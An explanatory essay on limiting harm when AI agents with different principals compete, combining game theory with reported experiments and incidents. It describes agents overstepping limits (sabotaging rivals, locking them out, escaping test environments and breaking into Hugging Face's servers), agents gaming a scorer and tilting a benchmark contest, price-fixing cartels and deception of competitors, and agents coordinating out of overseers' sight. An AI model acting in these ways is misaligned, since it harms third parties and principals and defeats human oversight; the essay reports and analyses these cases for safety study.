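# Limiting the damage when AI agents compete, and why human institutions have struggled to do the same

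## What does it mean to limit the damage when AI agents compete?

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking actions. It plans a step, acts by running code, sending a message or buying something, then looks at the result and plans again. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Agents with different principals now share software, markets and networks, and they can cause harm as a group even when each does its own job well. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government that drew on talks with industry, found that few companies connect their agents to one another on purpose. But agents working for different people can already affect each other through shared documents, calendars and codebases.

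A small example shows most of the problem. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, describes an experiment in which three agents are each assigned to rewrite the same Python program, which runs on a server. One agent has to use Rust, another Go and the third TypeScript, and none of them knows at the start that the others exist. If the server can run only one version at a time, any progress the Rust agent makes sets the other two back.

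No agent here is malfunctioning and no principal is malicious. Suppose all three principals would prefer a working program in another principal's chosen language to one that changes language every ten minutes. Settling on any one language would then be a Pareto improvement, meaning a change that leaves at least one party better off and none worse off. The agents may still fail to settle on one, because they can be stuck in an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. An agent that stops overwriting the program while the others continue just loses. Limiting the damage means getting groups like this one out of such equilibria, or reducing the harm they suffer while stuck in them.

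### A prisoner's dilemma, worked through

In a simplified version of the case, two agents, Rust and Go, each have two choices. An agent can restrain itself by leaving the server alone and asking the humans which language they want, or it can exploit by overwriting the other's work and locking it out. The scores below measure how well each outcome serves each agent's principal, with the Rust side first. They are the conventional scores, as in New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma*.

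| | Go agent restrains | Go agent exploits |
|---|---|---|
| **Rust agent restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Rust agent exploits** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the Go agent shows restraint, the Rust agent gets 3 by doing the same and 5 by exploiting. If the Go agent exploits, the Rust agent gets 0 by showing restraint and 1 by exploiting. The Rust agent therefore does better by exploiting whatever the Go agent does, and the same is true for the Go agent. So both exploit and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had shown restraint.

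That outcome is the only equilibrium in the table. From 3 and 3, either agent gains by switching. From 5 and 0, the agent with 0 gains by switching. From 1 and 1, an agent that switches alone drops to 0. Any four scores make a prisoner's dilemma if the lone exploiter does best, mutual restraint comes next, mutual exploitation after that, and the lone restrainer does worst. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, at the RAND Corporation, tested a game with this structure on two colleagues in 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). Albert Tucker supplied the story about two prisoners and a prosecutor.

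Talking alone does not help. Each agent can promise restraint but still does better by breaking the promise, whether or not it believes the other agent's promise. For restraint to hold, something has to change the scores, or the agents have to expect to meet again.

### Why loyal agents do not remove it

The problem would remain even if engineers could build agents that faithfully serve their principals. The scores in the table are already the principals' scores, so a perfectly loyal agent would still exploit.

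The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?* (1979), made the same point about people with duties to their own children, clients or patients. When everyone puts the people in their care first, all of those people can end up worse off. His Parent's Dilemma, which *Solving Prisoners Dilemma* (2005) quotes from his later book *Reasons and Persons*, has two parents who cannot communicate. Each can give their own child some benefit, or enable the other parent to give theirs a somewhat larger one. If these benefits are worth 2 and 3, each child gets 2 when both parents favour their own, and 3 when both help the other's. If only one parent helps the other's child, that parent's own child gets 0 and the other child gets 5. These are the payoffs from the earlier table with a 2 in place of the 1, although neither parent here is selfish.

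Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, expressed this mathematically for AI agents. They separate problems of control, where an agent fails to follow its principal's wishes, from problems of cooperation, where agents that do follow them work badly together. They prove that even under perfect control, where each agent shares its principal's preferences exactly and never makes a mistake, some games have a single equilibrium in which the group loses almost everything it could have had. For example, suppose two sides each choose whether to exploit the other. If both hold back, each gets 100 points. If only one exploits, it gets 101 and the other gets 0. If both exploit, each gets 1. Whatever the other side does, exploiting earns one point more than holding back, so both exploit and each ends up with 1 point instead of 100.

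Their opening example shows that an outcome that is better for the group may require compensation before every member has a reason to accept it. Two self-driving cars can each take the motorway, worth 6, or the beach road, worth 2. Congestion takes 3 off each score if both pick the motorway, and 2 if both pick the beach road. Both cars take the motorway and score 3 each. Splitting up would score 6 and 2, which is a better total but not a Pareto improvement, because one passenger falls from 3 to 2. It becomes one only if the motorway passenger compensates the other. A transfer of 2 points, for example, would leave both with 4.

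If engineers built agents that cared about both principals equally, each agent would add up the two principals' scores in each cell (6, 5, 5 and 2) and restrain itself whatever the other did. Two such agents would get 3 for each principal. But if one principal sent an impartial agent and the other sent a loyal one, the first would get 0 and the second would get 5. The principals therefore face the same dilemma when they choose which kind of agent to send.

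Groups of real agents fall short in this way, though the dilemma is only part of the reason. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving every user with teams in which each user had their own agent. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents, which could message each other, achieved 30% of the best possible value, against 64% for a single agent. For Claude Sonnet 5 the figures were 12% and 32%. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%, which looks more like nobody taking charge of the priorities than like exploitation.

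### When the parties only need to match

Many encounters are easier than this. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road. If both keep left or both keep right, each scores 3; if they choose different sides, each scores 0. Game theorists call this a coordination game. It has two equilibria, one with both drivers on the left and one with both on the right, and in either one, neither driver gains by switching sides alone. Talking, which would be useless in a prisoner's dilemma, solves the problem here. If one driver signals "left", the other believes it because a lie would hurt the liar.

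In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) sort the ways a group of agents can fail by what the agents want and whether anyone wants them to cooperate. One such failure is miscoordination, in which agents share a goal but cannot fit their actions together. As an example, they trained one GPT-3.5 model, now several generations old, on the American rule of pulling right for an emergency vehicle, and another on the Indian rule of pulling left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

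Conflict, in this sense, is any outcome between agents with partly different goals where a Pareto improvement was possible, meaning that at least one agent could have done better without any other doing worse. War and lawsuits count, but so does something as mild as an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. If everyone's assistant does this, nobody can book a table even though many will go unused. The three rewriting agents are also in conflict.

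Many conflicts concern a commons, a resource that many can use and that overuse can ruin. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) studies AI agents that draw on a shared energy reserve. Each withdrawal meets one agent's current demand, but many withdrawals leave less for the whole group later. The payoffs work as in a prisoner's dilemma with more players. Suppose ten agents share a reserve, and whenever one takes an extra unit, it gains 1 but the group loses 2, spread evenly. The taker gains 1 and loses only 0.2, so it comes out ahead. When all ten do it, each gains 1 and loses 2. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by a choice that leaves everyone worse off if all make it.

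Collusion is cooperation that harms third parties. German petrol stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017. Assad and colleagues, in a 2020 working paper summarised by Hammond and colleagues, found that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors. This can happen without any developer intending it, because an algorithm that adjusts prices to increase profit can settle on matching a competitor's high price when that earns more than undercutting it.

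What counts as damage depends on whose losses are included. The same table can describe two petrol stations, with "restrain" meaning keeping the price high. The stations would prefer payoffs of 3 and 3, but their customers are better off when the stations stay at 1 and 1, and competition law exists largely to keep them there. So a Pareto improvement for the agents' principals can harm people whose payoffs aren't in the table, and anyone designing a mechanism to help rivals cooperate needs to identify those people.

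Fixing one failure can also make another more likely. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a 2026 article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, worries that training agents to defer to a team makes them more likely to collude, while training them to compete may teach them to exploit. An agent that sticks firmly to its own task is harder for a bad group to recruit, but also more likely to end up in a turf war.

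### Preventing, capping and repairing

There are three ways to deal with the rewriting agents. The principals could agree on a language before anyone starts, which prevents the clash. The server could refuse further changes after the fifth overwrite in an hour, which limits the damage. Or an engineer could restore last night's backup and compensate whoever lost work, which repairs the damage. Reid and colleagues divide controls for organisations that deploy agents into two kinds. Prevention controls interrupt the path from risky conditions to failure, and recovery controls detect a failure under way and limit its consequences. It is also useful to distinguish limiting a loss from repairing it, because a system can do one well and the other badly.

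Suppose a clash between agents has a one in ten chance of happening and would cost 1,000, so the average loss is 100. Halving the chance, capping the cost at 500, or recovering half the money afterwards would each cut the average to 50. But if the clash happens, it still costs 1,000 with prevention alone and 500 with a cap. With repair, somebody bears the full 1,000 until the money arrives, and no amount of money can undo some losses, such as the leak of medical records.

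The aims can also conflict. In the prisoner's dilemma, a fine of 3 for any exploiter prevents the clash. It lowers the exploiter's scores from 5 to 2 and from 1 to −2, so restraint scores higher whatever the other agent does. A cap that softens the mutual fight, raising its score from 1 to 2, doesn't prevent the clash, and if the agents meet repeatedly it may make restraint harder to sustain by weakening the threat of retaliation. Suppose each agent restrains itself until the other exploits, and then exploits in every later round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this strategy GRIM and traces it to John Nash's comments on Flood and Dresher's experiment. With the original scores, the threat is enough to sustain restraint if the chance of another round is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or one half. With the softer fight, that chance must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 2), or two thirds.

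Norms, which are shared written or unwritten rules about acceptable conduct, mainly help prevent conflict. A norm that agents check who else is working on a program before they change it might have prevented the conflict between the three rewriters. Binding agreements also help prevent conflict, with the support of commitment devices, which are arrangements that penalize breaking a promise or make it impossible. A related idea, the safe Pareto improvement, is closer to a cap. The principals change their agents' instructions in a way that is sure to leave no principal worse off, however the agents would have played the original game. The agents may still clash, but over something that does less damage.

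Circuit breakers are a simple kind of cap. They halt activity automatically when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. Stock exchanges use them to pause trading when prices move too far. Some loss has usually occurred before a circuit breaker trips.

Limits on irreversible actions mainly keep repair possible. An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects or adequately make up for them. Under such a limit, the Rust agent can replace the Go version if it keeps a copy, but it cannot delete the backups. The limit also caps losses, since the worst ones tend to be irreversible.

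Enforcement across owners means detecting and penalising breaches when no single company controls all the agents. It prevents damage by deterring breaches, as the fine of 3 does, and repairs damage when the penalty goes to the injured party. The law is unsettled on who should pay. Hammond and colleagues point out that it is often unclear who is responsible for a single agent's actions, and harder still to divide the blame among several. Joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect the whole sum from any one of the wrongdoers, might help with dividing the blame once courts have decided who the wrongdoers are. The preventive mechanisms also depend on enforcement. For example, if nobody collects the fine, exploiting a restrained opponent still yields 5.

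## How do today's AI agents behave when their goals clash?

The experiment with three agents rewriting one program tests this directly. Anthropic designed it after noticing similar behaviour in real use. In each run, three copies of the same Claude model worked from separate virtual machines (simulated computers) and had four hours to rewrite the program running on a fourth. Anthropic did 120 runs for each model.

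Every model behaved badly at first. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, so they sabotaged the others while protecting their own work, though nobody had told them to. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down the competing versions, and disguised hostile code as another agent's.

A run could end in four ways. One agent could win by force, usually by cutting off the others' access to the server. All but one could give up, which Anthropic calls passivity. All three could agree to a truce. Or they could still be fighting when the four hours ran out. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, two of the older models, ended by force or never settled. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the more capable Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, and 98% of the Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce.

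Truces became possible when agents worked out that their rivals had conflicting instructions and were not simply hostile. In many of these runs, they left apologies in the shared files, removed their hostile code, explained the clash and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon," referring to a background program it had disguised.

The 98% figure overstates how gently Mythos 5 behaved because it only measures how each run ended. In some runs with Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview, one agent locked the others out, then reversed this and negotiated. A principal whose agent was locked out for an hour would still have lost an hour of work.

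In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents settled the conflict with a tournament. They measured how well the program performed in each language, and the winner kept the server. In one case, the Rust agent's private reasoning shows it looking for a measure that the others would accept as neutral but that Rust would probably win, while being "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the Go and TypeScript agents conceded gracefully and abandoned their users' instructions.

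That outcome may well be a Pareto improvement on four hours of sabotage. But the agents that conceded gave away something that belonged to their users, in a contest that one competitor had helped to tilt. They did not show the kind of restraint that an agent shows when it stops fighting and asks its principal.

Anthropic designed the clash so that the three agents' goals could not all be met, and it tested only its own models, using three copies of the same model each time. It is hard to know which way using copies biases the results. A proposal that seems fair to one copy will probably seem fair to another, which should make truces easier than between agents from rival companies. But copies also escalate in similar ways, and a different kind of agent in the group might have backed down sooner.

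### Price fixing, with and without a private channel

In another of Anthropic's experiments, the agents had reason to compete on price but mostly didn't, which was bad for their customers. Between three and eight agents played a Bertrand pricing game, in which sellers of the same product each set a price and customers look for the cheapest. Each agent paid the same wholesale price, 10 in one example, and aimed to maximise its own profit.

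In the textbook version, competition removes most of the profit. If a competitor charges 15, a seller that charges 14.99 takes the whole market, so the competitor drops to 14.98, and they keep undercutting each other until the price is close to 10. Anthropic's agents anticipated this, and when they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

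Anthropic then removed all direct communication, and the agents still colluded. They could see each other's prices on a public listings board and matched them to the penny. Matching a high price can earn more than undercutting it, as with the pricing algorithms at German petrol stations.

Economists worried about this before language models could run a shop, and *Draining the Energy Commons* traces the concern to work by Calvano and colleagues (2020) on simpler pricing programs. Anthropic's result shows that it can also happen quickly, since its agents needed three rounds and no special training in the game. It also means that banning private messages between pricing agents would not be enough to prevent it, at least where prices are public.

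### Copies make the same choice

Copies of a model often act alike in situations where people tend to act differently. When Anthropic started 30 copies at the same moment and asked them to build a game together, 18 of them chose the same name for their branch of the code. In another test, Anthropic asked each agent in a group to make something impressive, and more than half picked one of two kinds of project. Although the agents could talk to each other, those with similar projects still ran into the same failures.

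In Anthropic's repeated version of the prisoner's dilemma, where the agents could also communicate, they all settled on the same strategy, but they all exploited at the same time and their scores collapsed. In principle, this sameness could have helped them cooperate. If two copies always choose alike, the only possible results in the earlier table are 3 each and 1 each, and both should prefer 3.

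In the most dramatic case, agents competed for places in a queue for computing jobs on a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they each set up background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. Each agent presumably thought it sensible to make requests more often, because doing so improves an agent's chances as long as the others don't do it too.

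Damage is harder to limit when agents are alike. Suppose 100 agents each have a 1% chance of making some costly mistake on a given day. If their mistakes are independent, about one agent a day will make it. If they are copies that make it together, all 100 will make it on about one day in 100, and none will on the other days. The average is the same, but a reserve fund or repair team sized for one mistake a day will be too small for 100 at once. Anderson concludes that the model monitoring a group of agents should be a different one, ideally from a different family, so that it doesn't share their mistakes.

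Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than its test groups, since they will have different histories and makers. That seems right, although Anthropic also expects that many agents facing the same situation will still be more alike than people would be.

### Fishing from a simulated lake

The job queue is a commons. GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), which Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a standard test of how agents manage one. Agents play fishers sharing a lake, herders sharing a pasture, or factories sharing a river. They choose how much to take, discuss it, and choose again.

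*Theory of Scene* (2026) uses a version of the game without the discussion. The lake holds up to 100 units of fish. In each round, every agent privately chooses how much to catch, all the catches are taken at the same time, and the remaining stock doubles, up to 100. If the stock falls below 5, the lake collapses. The game lasts at most 12 rounds.

With five agents, a catch of 10 each leaves 50 fish, which double back to 100. The group can repeat this until the last round, and each agent collects 120. If each takes 12, the first round leaves 40 fish, which grow to 80, and the second leaves 20, which grow to 40. In the third round the agents try to take 60 fish, but only 40 are left, so they empty the lake and each ends up with about 32. Taking two extra fish per round reduces each agent's total by almost three quarters.

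According to the summary in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), only a small fraction of models kept the resource alive in the first tests, and most failures came from an inability to reason about the long-term effects of taking too much. If so, many of these agents took too much because they didn't foresee the consequences, not because they were exploiting each other as in the prisoner's dilemma. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) notes that the larger commercial models survived more often, which suggested that the problem might fade as models improved.

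Later work supports that hope only in part. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* describes a 2025 experiment in which agents that explicitly considered future consequences managed a shared resource better than short-sighted ones. But *Draining the Energy Commons* cites experiments by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) and Yadav and colleagues (2026) in which stronger reasoning did not reliably lead to cooperation, and capable models failed to coordinate even when coordinating required no sacrifice. Stronger reasoning can also let an agent work out that its own restraint mostly benefits others.

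In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (September 2026), five agents fish in a shared lake and set their own rules. They discuss possible rules, write them as short computer programs and vote on them. These programs can fine an agent for taking too much, move fish from one agent to another, or expel an agent from the group. In the harshest setting, fishing alone can't feed all five.

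The agents readily drafted laws that would have saved the group, including laws to remove members, but then voted them down. Many people would also vote against expelling one of five fishers so that the other four can live, and the agents voiced ethical concerns throughout, so the votes were not simply a failure to cooperate. The agents' willingness to sacrifice themselves or others could also be steered in the experiment, so the votes probably reflect the set-up as much as the models.

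Much of this literature also relies on outdated models. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (August 2026) ran GovSim on GPT-4.1, Qwen-3-32B and Llama 3.3, which are far weaker than the models in Anthropic's experiments. GovSim results on models like these are weak evidence of how the strongest agents of late 2026 would manage a shared lake.

### A year of running vending machines

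Vending-Bench Arena uses models closer to the frontier and mixes models from different companies. Andon Labs, a startup in San Francisco, built it from a test in which one agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. In the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade and send money, and each agent's score is its final bank balance.

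In February 2026 Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel to fix prices there. Anthropic later blamed this and similar conduct, including lying, threatening rivals and refusing refunds, on two parts of the model's training, one that taught business skills and one that taught it to resist agents that tried to exploit it. Anthropic left both out when it trained Opus 4.8, and Anderson writes that the bad behaviour then disappeared.

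In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, published in May, Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often than its predecessor. It found no other deception. However, the new model made less money overall. It accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those its predecessor negotiated, and in one run it paid over $9,000 for an overpriced "membership". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model similarly reports markedly better honesty in agentic work but somewhat less resistance to some attacks, such as instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.

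The comparison doesn't isolate one cause, since Opus 4.8 probably differed from its predecessor in other ways too. The improvement also did not last. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that when Claude Fable 5, a more capable model, competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only one of the three to start price collusion. It also planned to turn a competitor into a dependent customer whose supplies it would control. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

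Members of a cartel can face a prisoner's dilemma, as a round in July showed. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, were competing to sell drinks that they all bought at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026).

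Suppose 30 customers a day always buy the cheapest drink. If all three sellers charge $2.15, each serves 10 customers at a profit of 65 cents, making $6.50. If Sol charges $2.14, he serves all 30 at a profit of 64 cents and makes $19.20, while the others make nothing until they respond. Each seller has the same incentive to undercut the others. Customers benefit when a cartel falls apart, though here they saved only one cent per drink.

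Sol finished first in a vending game with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) describes Opus 5 inventing supplier bids, breaking truces and ignoring refunds in its vending tests. Five days before the news reports, Anthropic had said Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both accounts can be true, because a model that is honest with its user may still deceive a competitor when its instructions reward only the final balance. TechRepublic rightly cautions that behaviour in a game doesn't prove the model would do the same in a live business.

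### The intrusion on Hugging Face

The most serious case so far was a real incident in July 2026. It began with cooperation between AI agents that OpenAI was testing and had meant to work alone. Together, they got out of their isolated test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour to training. On 12 May, an agent left a note on a shared internal server asking other agents for a missing file. Others found they could use the server as a message board. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who handled a security problem on the same server in early July did not understand its significance. They rebuilt the server, which happened to wipe the board. Testing resumed, and the agents had a new board by 8 July.

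The test was ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of these may have no solution. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that came up on the board. The agents that drove the incident were stuck, and most were copies of an unreleased research model.

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which roughly 1,200 used the board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, according to Fortune (2026). The agents still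 ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI didn't know either. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, six days after the attack had ended, and the company linked it to the break-in the next day. OpenAI's usual systems for monitoring its models' reasoning were not running on these tests. The company says that the current version of those systems would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

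These agents organised themselves more impressively than any in the experiments above. They divided up the work and developed signals for pausing and vetoing. Some risked failing their own task to run experiments that could teach the group something useful, a sacrifice that social dilemmas usually discourage. It helped that most of them wanted the same thing, a general way to pass tasks that looked impossible. When they got in each other's way, they behaved more like the three rewriters. One agent blocked another's work with constant uploads and ignored requests to stop.

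OpenAI and METR agree on most of this, but they emphasise different motives. OpenAI says that a primary driver of the incident was the agents' search for solutions online. METR found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents could already produce the hidden code for any task. By its account, they attacked Hugging Face mainly because they believed an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the code, and they wanted to learn how to fool it. OpenAI also describes this belief, so the two accounts differ less than some headlines suggested. The belief was wrong, as OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

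It is less clear how much the group changed its members. Some agents cited their peers as a reason to carry on, and Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, quotes one that reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". Another agent had paused because it recognised that attacking a real company was wrong, but when a peer posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it treated the message as authorisation. However, Anderson points out that agents probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the group may have attracted the worst-behaved agents as well as making them worse.

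Some agents refused. OpenAI quotes one that looked at the board, called the activity "clearly unethical" and left. OpenAI also reports that others took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. This evidence is new, since Anderson wrote on the day these reports came out that there was no evidence yet that any agent had tried to stop the group. None of OpenAI's examples shows an agent alerting a person.

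Both accounts have limits. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and looked almost entirely at the period from 7 to 13 July. There was so much material that the team relied heavily on AI agents to read it. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says the report notes any removals important to its conclusions. METR did not check OpenAI's claims about its safeguards. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had not published the prompt it gave the agents, which makes it harder to judge how far the instructions encouraged their behavior.

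OpenAI believes the unauthorised messages began as a side effect of training agents to work in teams. If that is right, other companies should expect something similar. In one early sign of this, the UK AI Security Institute reported in August that copies of Mythos 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs, though Anderson considers that case less serious.

### Does greater capability bring more restraint?

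The rewriting experiment is the best evidence that considering what other agents are trying to do helps resolve conflicts. Newer Claude models reached truces where older ones fought to the end, and Anthropic attributes part of the difference to this ability. It also helps when agents have no conflict. In another Anthropic test, groups of four agents had to choose between two options when the facts they needed were divided among them. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time.

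Some of the apparent progress comes from agents avoiding each other. When Anthropic had large groups of agents build a game, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 kept proposing conflicting code changes and then abandoning them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview finished most of their changes, mainly by staying out of each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and got its changes accepted. Working in separate files is a good way to prevent clashes, but it doesn't help when three agents need the same server.

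Greater capability also lets an agent do more damage before it de-escalates. Anthropic found that its Mythos models often locked out the others before looking for a productive solution, and warns that more capable models can take forceful action faster. In the OpenAI incident, the agents responsible had reasoned at enormous length, and some agents turned to riskier strategies as they reasoned for longer. A weaker model might have been just as inclined to cheat but failed.

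The vending results suggest that training affects conduct more than capability does. Claude's conduct improved from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 and worsened with Fable 5, while capability rose throughout. Restraint also depends heavily on the instructions and software around a model. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in these tests could fall more than a hundredfold when it used the instructions and software from its public ChatGPT product, with the underlying model unchanged.

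Großmann argues that even well-aligned agents, meaning agents that do what people intend, can form harmful groups, and he cites Anthropic's study and the Hugging Face incident. The flooded job queue is a better example than the sabotage in that study or the break-in, because asking for a slot is harmless and the damage came from all the agents doing it so often. The sabotage and the break-in are not good examples because individual agents did things that no reasonable principal would have wanted.

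If the group's situation matters this much, changing the rules may do more than changing the model. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) proposes to test this by placing matched populations of agents under different rules and comparing their behavior. Anthropic's pricing game was a small step in that direction, but the result was discouraging. Removing the private channel changed how the agents colluded but did not stop them.

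People may also not choose to use the more honest agents. In the vending simulation, Opus 4.8 was more honest than its predecessor, but it earned less and was easier to cheat, so an owner who looked only at the bank balance would have kept the older model. Principals face the same dilemma when they decide whether to send an impartial agent or a loyal one, and a more capable model doesn't remove it.

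## Why do rivals fail to agree on limits that would help them both?

Governments have more ways to settle a dispute than the players in a prisoner's dilemma. They can negotiate for years, trade one issue against another and pay each other off, yet they still fight wars and build up weapons. The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that because war is destructive, there should be some settlement that both sides would prefer to it. An explanation of war therefore has to show what kept them from reaching that settlement, not just that each side expected to gain more than it lost by fighting. Fearon thought that most explanations fail to do this.

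Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100, such as a stretch of land. If they fight, the winner takes everything, but each side loses 15 whether or not it wins. If A wins with probability 0.6, A can expect 0.6 × 100 − 15 = 45 from fighting, and B can expect 0.4 × 100 − 15 = 25. Any split that gives A more than 45 and less than 75 leaves both better off than fighting would.

Fearon calls the gap between 45 and 75 the bargaining range. Its width, 30, equals the total the two sides would waste by fighting. If the prize is worth 1, A's chance of winning is p, and the costs of fighting are a for A and b for B, the range runs from p − a to p + b. The range still exists when the odds are lopsided, because a stronger A gets a larger share.

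The result assumes that both sides know there is one true probability, even if they disagree about what it is. It also assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake and that they can divide the prize in any way. Fearon leaves out leaders who benefit from a war while others suffer the harm, although he thinks they matter a great deal in practice.

### Secrets, and reasons to keep them

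Now suppose B puts A's chance of winning at 0.2. B expects 0.8 × 100 − 15 = 65 from a war and will accept nothing less, while A still wants at least 45. Those demands total 110, so no division of the 100 can satisfy both. Agreement is impossible whenever the gap between the two estimates (here 0.4) is larger than the combined cost of fighting as a share of the prize (here 0.3). If B's estimate of A's chance were 0.35, they could still agree, but only on a split that gave A between 45 and 50.

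Two rational parties with the same facts should reach the same estimate, so a wide gap between their estimates means that at least one of them knows something the other doesn't. They could close the gap by sharing what they know, but each also wants a good bargain, which gives it a reason to exaggerate or hide its strength.

Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russia turned down repeated offers of compromise over Korea and Manchuria because its leaders were almost certain they would win. Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had a 50% chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had better spies and knew how much its army had improved. But it could not usefully share this information, because Russia had no reason to believe mere claims, and proving them would have meant revealing its plan of attack, making the plan less likely to work.

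Even when both sides agree on the odds, one may not know how much the other minds fighting. Suppose A makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand without knowing whether B's losses from fighting would be 15 or 35. B will accept any share of at least 25 if its losses would be 15, and any share of at least 5 if they would be 35. A can demand 75, which B will accept in either case, or 95, which B will accept only if its losses would be high. If A thinks there is a 70% chance that they would be, and expects a war to be worth 45 to itself, demanding 95 is worth 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 45 = 80 on average, more than the 75 it could get safely. So A rationally takes a 30% risk of a war that neither side wants.

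B could announce its costs, but it would claim they were low whether or not that was true, so A would learn nothing. In July 1914, Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia. The German foreign secretary wrote to his ambassador in London that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". A state can make a warning more believable by mobilising troops, which a bluffing state might not risk. But mobilising is convincing largely because it makes war more likely.

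### Deals that one side will later want to break

Rivals can fail to agree even when they have no secrets from each other. Suppose everyone knows that one rival, A, is growing stronger. Its chance of winning is 0.6 this year and will be 0.9 from next year on. The prize is worth 100 in total, of which 10 comes in this year and 90 comes later.

B can expect 25 from fighting now. If it waits, a war next year will be worth 0.1 × 90 − 15 = −6 to B, so A can demand everything from then on and B will have to give in. Until then, A can give B at most this year's 10, so B does better to fight now. A lasting 60–40 split would have given A 60 and B 40, instead of the 45 and 25 they can expect from war.

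A would promise to stick to that split, but nothing would make it keep the promise once it was strong. Fearon points out that a declining state in B's position fears the peace it would have to accept later, and not necessarily an attack. The problem arises even if B has no suspicions about A's character, because both sides can see that A will have a reason to go back on the deal. One remedy is for A to give up whatever would have raised its chance to 0.9, which it can do by accepting limits on weapons.

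An advantage to striking first causes similar trouble. If A wins with probability 0.8 when it attacks first, and 0.4 when B does, a surprise attack is worth 65 to A and 45 to B. Each side would demand at least that much to keep the peace, and the demands again add up to 110. Repeated dealings can sustain restraint in a prisoner's dilemma, but they don't help if the first round eliminates the loser. Fearon compares the situation to two gunslingers with no sheriff. He doubts that a first-strike advantage has caused many wars alone, because the powers of 1914 had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks it more often narrows the bargaining range, which makes other problems more likely to end in war.

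### Prizes that nobody can split

Some prizes seem impossible to share. The Franco-Prussian war of 1870, for example, grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne. Fearon accepts that such a prize could lead rational states to war, but he finds this explanation less convincing than the other two because states can pay each other, make trades involving other issues or take turns. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out building contracts. When states can't make such arrangements, the reason is usually domestic politics.

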